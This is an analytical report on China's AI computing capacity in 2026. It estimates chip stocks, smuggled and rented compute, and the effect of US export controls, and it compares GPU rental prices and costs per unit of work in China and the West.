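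The right row to use depends on the question. The count of chips China owns shows how well the controls on chip sales have worked. An estimate of what Chinese labs can train should also include rented chips, at least while the labs can keep them. ChinaTalk's figures put smuggled and rented chips together at 52% of China's computing power. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) puts the share at almost half. The American measures of November 2026 therefore target about half of the computing power Chinese labs use.

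King's claim that China has less than 5% of the computing power of the United States is based on projections of what each country would own in 2026. It does not fit the stock at the end of 2025. If 72% of the 20 million H100e were in the United States, China's legal and domestic chips came to between 8% and 10% of the American total, or 13% with smuggled chips included.

The ratio for new chips is lower because American purchases have grown fast. Nvidia is expected to sell 23 million H100e in 2026, and Google's TPUs added 2 million in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If all American designers sell about 30 million and 72% of those stay in the United States, the country will gain over 21 million H100e that year. Huawei's 880,000 would be about 4% of that, and all legal and domestic Chinese supply would be between 5% and 6%.

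Feith, citing the Institute for Progress (IFP), gives a still lower figure, saying that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced computing power as the United States. This compares Huawei's production in one year with that of the whole United States, so it measures China's ability to make chips and is a poor guide to how many its labs can use.

### What 2026 has added

After Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, Erich Grunewald forecast that the country would acquire compute equivalent to 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. That is about 800,000 H100e, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. The table compares the forecast with the estimates for the year so far.

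| Route | Share of the forecast | Forecast (H100e) | Estimate for 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s bought legally | 60% | 480,000 | 60,000–96,000 |
| Huawei's domestic chips | 25% | 200,000 | 760,000–880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through front companies | 15% | 120,000 | perhaps 200,000–550,000 |

The smuggling estimate is the least certain. Its upper end is based on the $11 billion in SemiAnalysis' trade data, and its lower end is based on the assumption that less than half of that was AI chips for China.

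Grunewald was wrong about the mix of chips, mainly because he expected Beijing to let the H200s in. He thought they would supply most of China's new computing power, but hardly any arrived. He also underestimated Huawei, partly because the company found a use for slower memory. His total was slightly too low. Including about 200,000 H100e from other Chinese designers, China added somewhere between 1.2 and 1.7 million H100e that year, around the top of his range or slightly above it.

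He left out rented chips because the companies that rent them don't own them. But he expected ByteDance and Oracle's largest joint cluster in Southeast Asia to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That would be about 625,000 H100e, almost as much computing power as all of Huawei's chips in ChinaTalk's count.

Adding the chips China acquires in 2026 to its earlier stock suggests that it will own about 3 to 3.7 million H100e at the end of the year. World sales of around 30 million would bring the global stock to about 50 million, so China's share by ownership would fall from about 9% to 6 or 7% even though its stock would nearly double. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of new chips doubles every nine months worldwide, a pace China has not matched.

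In October 2026, IFP forecast that data centres abroad would supply about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2027, close to the 36% in ChinaTalk's count. The rule on remote access came a month later, so that share now depends on how many licences BIS grants.

### One total, many owners

Jensen Huang argued in April 2026 that China already had enough computing power to build the most advanced models. He said on a podcast that AI is a parallel problem, so China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replied that a single total hides large differences in quality.

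Huang's claim holds up arithmetically, since a stock of 2.8 million H100e is 22 times what Liang Wenfeng thought a model on the American scale would need. Space and electricity are not the obstacle either. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States. That is 43% of the American figure, a much higher ratio than for chips.

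But no Chinese lab has anything like the national total. About 224,000 H100e of it is H20s, which are poor at training, and most of the rest is serving users or split among dozens of companies that use different makes of chip. Xinhua reported that China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. American companies concentrate their computing power much more. By one estimate in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

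## What an hour of computing costs in China and in the West

In November 2026, a Chinese company could rent an H100 for about $2.50 an hour, slightly less than the going rate abroad, despite China's shortage of computing power. The shortage is much easier to see in the price of newer chips.

### The same H100 in two markets

Chinese landlords usually quote a monthly rent for a whole server with eight chips, while American ones quote dollars per chip-hour. The conversion is

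price per chip-hour = monthly rent ÷ (8 chips × 720 hours)

A server at 96,000 yuan a month therefore costs 16.7 yuan, or $2.49, per chip-hour. The table uses 7.1 yuan to the dollar for 2025 and 6.7 for 2026.

| H100 | Monthly rent in China (yuan per server) | China ($ per chip-hour) | Outside China ($ per chip-hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 50,000–60,000 | 1.22–1.47 | 1.70 (one-year contract) |
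| March–April 2026 | 80,000–90,000 | 2.07–2.33 | 2.35 (one-year contract) |
| June 2026 | 65,000 | 1.68 | |
| August 2026 | 76,000 (one-year minimum) | 1.97 | |
| November 2026 | 96,000 | 2.49 | 2.95 |

The first two Chinese figures come from TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026). The Chinese figures for June and November come from 王 and cover the region around Beijing. The August figure is a single offer in Zhejiang province, reported in SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026). The contract prices outside China come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), and the November price there comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

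The Chinese figures are not fully comparable because April's rents include rack costs and come from a different dealer. This may be why rents seem to drop before June. TrendForce's sources say rents have risen 20 to 30% since October 2025, but the rents they quote imply a larger increase. Around Beijing, where the first and last figures are more comparable, the rent rose 48% in five months.

An index from Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) supports the November figure. It stood at 16.535 yuan ($2.47) per chip-hour on 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). The index converts several kinds of chip into H100 equivalents, and the price includes the electricity the chips use but not staff or software (SMM, 2026). It also includes value-added tax, which American quotes normally leave out. Without the 13% tax, the Chinese price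 would be about $2.18.

Contract terms account for some of the remaining difference. SMM assumes a lease of at least a month, while many foreign quotes are for renting by the hour. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) cites a median of $3.39 an hour for the H100 abroad. The H100 was 15 to 35% cheaper in China, depending on which figures one compares. None of these figures comes from a complete record of actual deals, so the safer conclusion is only that the H100 was no more expensive in China.

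### Large clouds and small resellers

The price of a chip-hour can depend more on who owns the chip than on which country it is in. Amazon's cloud charged $5.97 per chip-hour in October 2026 for H100s reserved and paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated). Google's list price in July was about $11.06, while the cheapest small clouds charged $1.38 to $1.49 (IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026)). Prices for the same chip in the same country therefore varied roughly eightfold.

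Large clouds offer reliable machines, storage and other services that a business may already use, and big customers negotiate discounts from the list price. Some of the cheapest offers come from marketplaces where the owner can take the chip back at short notice. Comparing a small Chinese company that rents out chips with Google would therefore make Chinese computing look extremely cheap, while comparing Alibaba's list price with an American marketplace would make it look extremely expensive.

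The big Chinese clouds raised their list prices in the spring of 2026. TrendForce reports that Alibaba's prices for AI chips, including its own Zhenwu 810E, rose by 5 to 34% on 18 April. Tencent's rose by 5% on 9 May, after it ended free trials of some models in March. JD's cloud business promised to keep prices for its main products unchanged, although it acknowledged that hardware was getting more expensive. A company with spare capacity might hold its prices steady to win customers, so the increases don't prove that every Chinese cloud was full.

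Public price lists in Southeast Asia are aimed at small customers. *IP ServerOne launches NovaGPU* (Wong, 2025) reports that the Malaysian company charged 19.09 ringgit an hour, about $4.50, for a version of the H200 in June 2025. YTL AI Cloud's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists the much faster GB200 at 68.80 ringgit an hour, or about $17 at four ringgit to the dollar.

Large Chinese tenants abroad pay much less than that. Tencent's $1.2 billion contract in Japan covers 15,000 B200s, which works out to $3.04 per chip per hour if it runs for three years, or $1.83 if it runs for five. A company that can make such a large, long commitment gets B200s for about what others pay for the older H100.

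### When Nvidia chips were cheaper in China

In 2024 the Financial Times found that small Chinese cloud providers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while small American ones charged about $10. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper* and articles on many other websites repeated the figures, and people often used them to argue that export controls didn't work.

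The figures were plausible, because Chinese companies had legally bought nearly 200,000 A100s before the first controls, and smuggling added to the supply. According to TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs, cheaper than the US*, a start-up founder estimated that China had more than 100,000 H100s, which sold there for $23,000 to $30,000 each. The founder's number is a guess, but the resale price was close to what buyers paid elsewhere, so dealers evidently had chips to sell.

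The glut of data centres also kept rents down, because owners had already paid for their servers and gained from any rent above the running costs. Electricity for a 10-kilowatt server costs $576 a month, or less than 4,000 yuan, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so owners could cut rents a long way when demand was weak. TrendForce's dealer remembered H100 servers renting for as little as 40,000 to 50,000 yuan a month.

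Demand has since caught up, partly because AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. In November 2026, Nvidia told investors that renewed multi-year contracts for its Hopper chips cost up to twice as much as the old ones (张, *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强*, 2026). Outside China, the cloud company Nebius raised its prices by about 20% in October, its second increase of the year (中金在线, *GPU租赁价格再上调！算力供需缺口持续扩大 融资客提前埋伏这8股*, 2026).

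Rents also rose in countries that can buy as many Nvidia chips as Nvidia will sell them, and memory and other components became more expensive for everyone, so the increase in Chinese rents is not in itself evidence that export controls have started to have an effect. But a chip normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages. An A100 at 75 cents an hour in 2024 cost about $2.40 per H100e-hour, almost exactly what the H100 cost in China in November 2026, so two years of better chips had not made computing cheaper for Chinese customers.

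### What the rent pays for

Hardware is the largest part of the cost. As an illustration, suppose an eight-chip server costs $300,000 and the owner rents it out 80% of the time for four years, after which it is worth nothing. Four years have 35,040 hours, so

hardware cost per chip-hour = $300,000 ÷ (8 × 35,040 × 80%) = $1.34

Electricity adds much less. If the server draws 10 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill is 80 cents an hour, or 10 cents per chip. At the November rent of $2.95, that leaves about $1.51 for the building, cooling, network, staff, interest and the owner's profit.

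The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Illustrative server | Hardware cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| $300,000, in use 80% of the time for four years | $1.34 |
| In use for six years instead of four | $0.89 |
| Bought at 1.3 times the price | $1.74 |
| In use 50% of the time | $2.14 |
| Bought at 2.06 times the price | $2.76 |
| In use 25% of the time | $4.28 |

A legally bought server that stands idle three quarters of the time costs more per useful hour than a busy one bought from a smuggler at double the price. The cost of computing in China therefore depends heavily on how much data centres use their chips, and the industry there has started to argue about how to measure this. Zheng Zheng of a Shanghai network company points out in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) that a chip can be installed and assigned to a customer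 without doing anything useful. He wants operators to report how much of the time their chips complete real work.

### Cheap electricity

Cheap electricity helps China build data centres quickly, but it barely changes the price of an hour on a chip. Electricity that is 3 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper saves the 10-kilowatt server 30 cents an hour, or about 4 cents per chip. Even free electricity would save only 10 cents per chip, a small fraction of the $1.42 that a 2.06-fold mark-up adds to the hardware cost.

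Huawei's chips use about twice as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same arithmetic, so a Chinese data centre that runs them needs power at about half the price to match the electricity bill of one that runs Nvidia's. Zheng says that data centres' customers are in regions that lack power, not in those where it is cheap.

Subsidies for computing itself can be worth more. A voucher covering 30% of the bill would save a small company renting H100s at the November price about 5 yuan, or 75 cents, per chip-hour. Vouchers have yearly limits, so the savings are too small to matter to a large lab.

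### Mark-ups on smuggled chips

Two smuggling deals for which both the maker's price and the resale price are known suggest how large the mark-up was before 2026. In one, about 2,000 chips that cost roughly $50 million from the maker sold for $103 million in China, about 2.1 times as much. In the other, 4,800 chips that cost $180 million sold for $230 million, about 28% more. Epoch AI considers 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price typical.

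The two deals look less different per chip. The first seller got about $51,500 for each and the second about $47,900. What differed was mostly the purchase price, $25,000 in one case and $37,500 in the other. Buyers in China apparently faced something like a market price, and a smuggler's profit depended on how cheaply he could get the servers. (The two sets of chips may not have been identical, so this is only a rough comparison.)

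These mark-ups are far too low for late 2026. According to IntuitionLabs, the Financial Times reported that black-market prices of restricted Nvidia chips more than doubled in the first half of the year, and by October a B300 server in China cost more than five times the price in most countries. CryptoRank's *Nvidia B300 server prices in China surge amid supply crunch* reports that Reuters' sources blamed the crackdown on smuggling for reducing supply, while Chinese technology companies wanted more chips than before.

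Older chips also gained value. One company in TrendForce's report bought an H200 server for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025, and it was worth 3 million yuan after more than a year of use. By the end of October 2026, such servers cost over 6 million yuan.

### An hour on a Blackwell chip

Under the same illustrative assumptions of four years at 80% use, the hardware for a B300 costs about $2.50 per hour of use at the foreign price and $12.65 at October's Chinese price. A lab that buys on the grey market therefore pays about $10 more per chip for each hour of use, not counting electricity or staff.

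Renting a Blackwell chip is expensive in the West too, so this disadvantage is smaller than it seems. EconoTimes gives implied prices of $10.85 an hour for the B300 and $9.52 for the B200 in late November. Those figures look high. *Compute is revenue*, from the Singaporean bank UOB, put the B200 at about $5.42 in the middle of the year, and spot rents rose only 28% between May and November, according to the data company Silicon Data (钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*). Together these suggest about $7 an hour for the B200 in November.

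Even at $7, the rent is more than twice the hardware cost, so a Western start-up that needs Blackwells at short notice also pays extra because they are scarce. The full fivefold disadvantage applies to a Chinese company competing with an American one that can buy servers directly or sign a long contract, as the large American labs do. For most of 2026, those labs and the big cloud companies took nearly all the new chips on contracts of up to five years, leaving very few for anyone who wanted to rent for less than three years, as 中华网's *英伟达GPU价格首次环比下跌有何影响 市场供需分化显现* (2026) reports from SemiAnalysis' data.

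Outside China, contract prices for renting the newest chips, the B300 and GB300, fell 10% in November. For most contract lengths, this was the first monthly fall on record. SemiAnalysis attributes it to new capacity, not weaker demand. That capacity includes about 300 megawatts that data centres had rented to foreign customers and must now offer to others because of the US rule on remote access.

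Depending on the chips, 300 megawatts could power between 220,000 and 360,000 H100e, or a fifth to a third of the computing power ChinaTalk thought Chinese companies were renting abroad. It seems likely, given the rule's purpose, that most of the lost customers were Chinese. If so, the rule is already making computing slightly cheaper for their foreign competitors, while those customers will be bidding against each other at home for servers that cost 19 million yuan.

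### What an Ascend costs per unit of work

Huawei's older chips are the cheapest to rent. In July 2026 an operator in the Yangtze Delta offered a server with eight Ascend 910B2s for 13,500 yuan a month, less than a quarter of the rent for an H100 server, according to SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026). But each chip does less work, so the useful comparison is

cost per H100e-hour = rent per chip-hour ÷ speed relative to an H100

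With 16-bit numbers, a 910B does 0.38 times as many operations per second as an H100. Both chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit integers, so the ratio hardly changes for jobs that can use them. But only the H100 supports 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). The 910B has to use 16-bit numbers for FP8 jobs, which lowers the ratio to 0.19.

| Offer | Yuan per chip-hour | Yuan per H100e-hour, 16-bit work | Yuan per H100e-hour, FP8 work |
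|---|---|---|---|
| 910B2, cheapest operator | 2.34 | 6.2 | 12.3 |
| 910B2, another operator | 2.61 | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| 910B2, public price online | 3.82 | 10.1 | 20.1 |
| H100, around Beijing, June | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

At rated speeds, the cheapest Ascend costs a little over half as much as the H100 for the same amount of 16-bit work and slightly more for FP8 work. Serving users depends more on memory speed, and a 910B has 48% of the H100's. Matching an hour of the H100's memory speed with 910Bs would therefore cost 4.9 to 8 yuan, a good price for a company whose model already runs on them.

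Poorly adapted software can easily cancel the Ascend's price advantage. If programs achieved only 55% as large a share of the Ascend's theoretical speed as of the H100's, the cheapest Ascend offer would cost as much as an H100 for the same work, even at 16-bit precision. Customers also have to pay engineers to adapt their programs, and only a large company can spread that cost over thousands of chips. A low hourly rent doesn't help when a training run can't finish on Ascends at all, as happened to DeepSeek.

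SMM found that the 910B2 was hard to rent out even at these prices, while the 910C was in short supply. The main obstacle for the 910B2 was location, which a lower rent would not have solved. Interested companies wanted to add the servers to clusters in their own data centres, but the operators' machines were in other buildings and difficult to move.

### Low rents during a shortage

The 910B2 is an extreme case of a wider problem. "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," Zheng said at a conference in Shanghai in November. Training needs large clusters, while inference can use small ones. Chips are busy in the daytime and idle at night, and their owners don't charge less at night to even out demand. An average across all this computing is a poor guide to the price of what a leading lab needs.

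SMM's daily reports show how small the supply can be. In August, SMM reported that a data centre in Zhejiang had one H100 server available, at a rent of 76,000 yuan. A lab couldn't necessarily rent 1,000 such servers for 76 million yuan, because there may be no landlord in China with that many free in one building. SMM also reported in July that individual servers with the RTX 4090, a graphics card that people also use for AI, rented for about 7,000 yuan a month, while large clusters had sold out.

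The same split exists in the West. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns and rents AI chips, said after the November price fall that rents for large clusters with fast links were still rising steeply and that only small and medium-sized clusters had become cheaper. Musk has an interest in that view, since SpaceX plans to rent out a lot of capacity, but it fits SemiAnalysis' account that the biggest customers buy up the biggest sites.

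Another reason for low rents is that many landlords bought their chips when they were cheaper. In August an H200 server in China rented for 140,000 yuan a month, or 24.3 yuan per chip-hour. With the same four years and 80% use as before, the hardware cost depends on when the owner bought the server:

- at 2.45 million yuan in February 2025, it is 10.9 yuan per chip-hour, less than half the rent
- at 6 million yuan in late October 2026, it is 26.8 yuan, more than the August rent.

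An early buyer can make a good profit at a rent that would ruin someone who bought later at a higher price. Unless rents rise a lot, hardly anybody will buy new servers at grey-market prices to rent them out, so the supply of rented chips will stop growing. A lab that needs more chips than existing owners can rent out will then have to buy them at grey-market prices. The gap between rents and purchase prices is even wider for the B300. CryptoRank gives a top rent of 190,000 yuan a month on short contracts. At that rent, an owner who had paid 19 million yuan would need more than eight years to recover the money.

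Prices also depend on how new the chips are. SMM's index covers the H100, A100, H20, 910B and RTX 4090, but none of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are all on sale abroad. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracked posted prices at 75 providers from October 2024 to November 2026. The median for the newest group of chips, which includes the B200 and B300, rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour. For the group that includes the H100 and A100, it rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. The mix of providers changed over that time, but an index limited to older chips would have missed most of the increase.

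In August, Chinese customers paid about 84% more for an H200 than for an H100, though both do arithmetic at the same speed. They were evidently paying for the H200's larger and faster memory, which suggests that they wanted the chip mainly for inference.

Some kinds of computing became cheaper during the shortage. In early December, small investors who had bought graphics cards to rent out were losing money after the price of one card fell by 4,000 yuan in two weeks, according to 钛媒体's *一张显卡两周跌4000块，算力租赁的“房东”们被套住了*. A surplus of graphics cards at small sites doesn't help a lab that wants to train a model on 50,000 connected accelerators.

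### Cheap tokens are not cheap chips

Chinese models are very cheap to use. SMM's index of token prices stood at 13.495 yuan, about $2, per million tokens on 20 November. 王 puts the average price of Chinese services at less than an eighth of what foreign ones charge. It is tempting to conclude that the computing behind them must also be cheap, but the price of a token depends at least as much on the model:

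computing cost per million tokens = rent per chip-hour ÷ millions of tokens per chip-hour

Suppose two models run on H100s that cost 16.5 yuan an hour. If a small model produces 5 million tokens per chip-hour, its computing costs 3.3 yuan per million tokens. If a model ten times the size produces half a million, its computing costs 33 yuan per million. Even if the small model's owner paid twice as much for chips, its tokens would cost a fifth as much as the large model's. These numbers are invented, but Chinese labs do rely on getting more tokens from each chip-hour. They have few chips, so they build models with few active parameters and use methods like DeepSeek's compressed attention to serve more users per chip. Scarce computing can therefore lead to low token prices.

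Prices can also be low because sellers accept small margins or losses. After the rush to build language models in 2023, competition cut the price of access to Chinese models by more than 90%, according to Wang. Some of that drop came from better methods and some from companies cutting prices to gain market share, which Alibaba can do for much longer than a start-up can.

The average also doesn't account for differences in what customers are buying. A foreign company that charges eight times as much may be selling a more capable model, at a higher profit margin, to customers who would not accept the cheaper one. The price difference is therefore some evidence about competition between AI services, but very little about the cost of chips.

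Cheap tokens worsen the chip shortage in one respect, because serving the demand for them takes up chips that the labs could use for training, as Justin Lin of Alibaba complained. In one week of November, Chinese models handled 119 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, and stayed ahead of American ones for the 29th week in a row.
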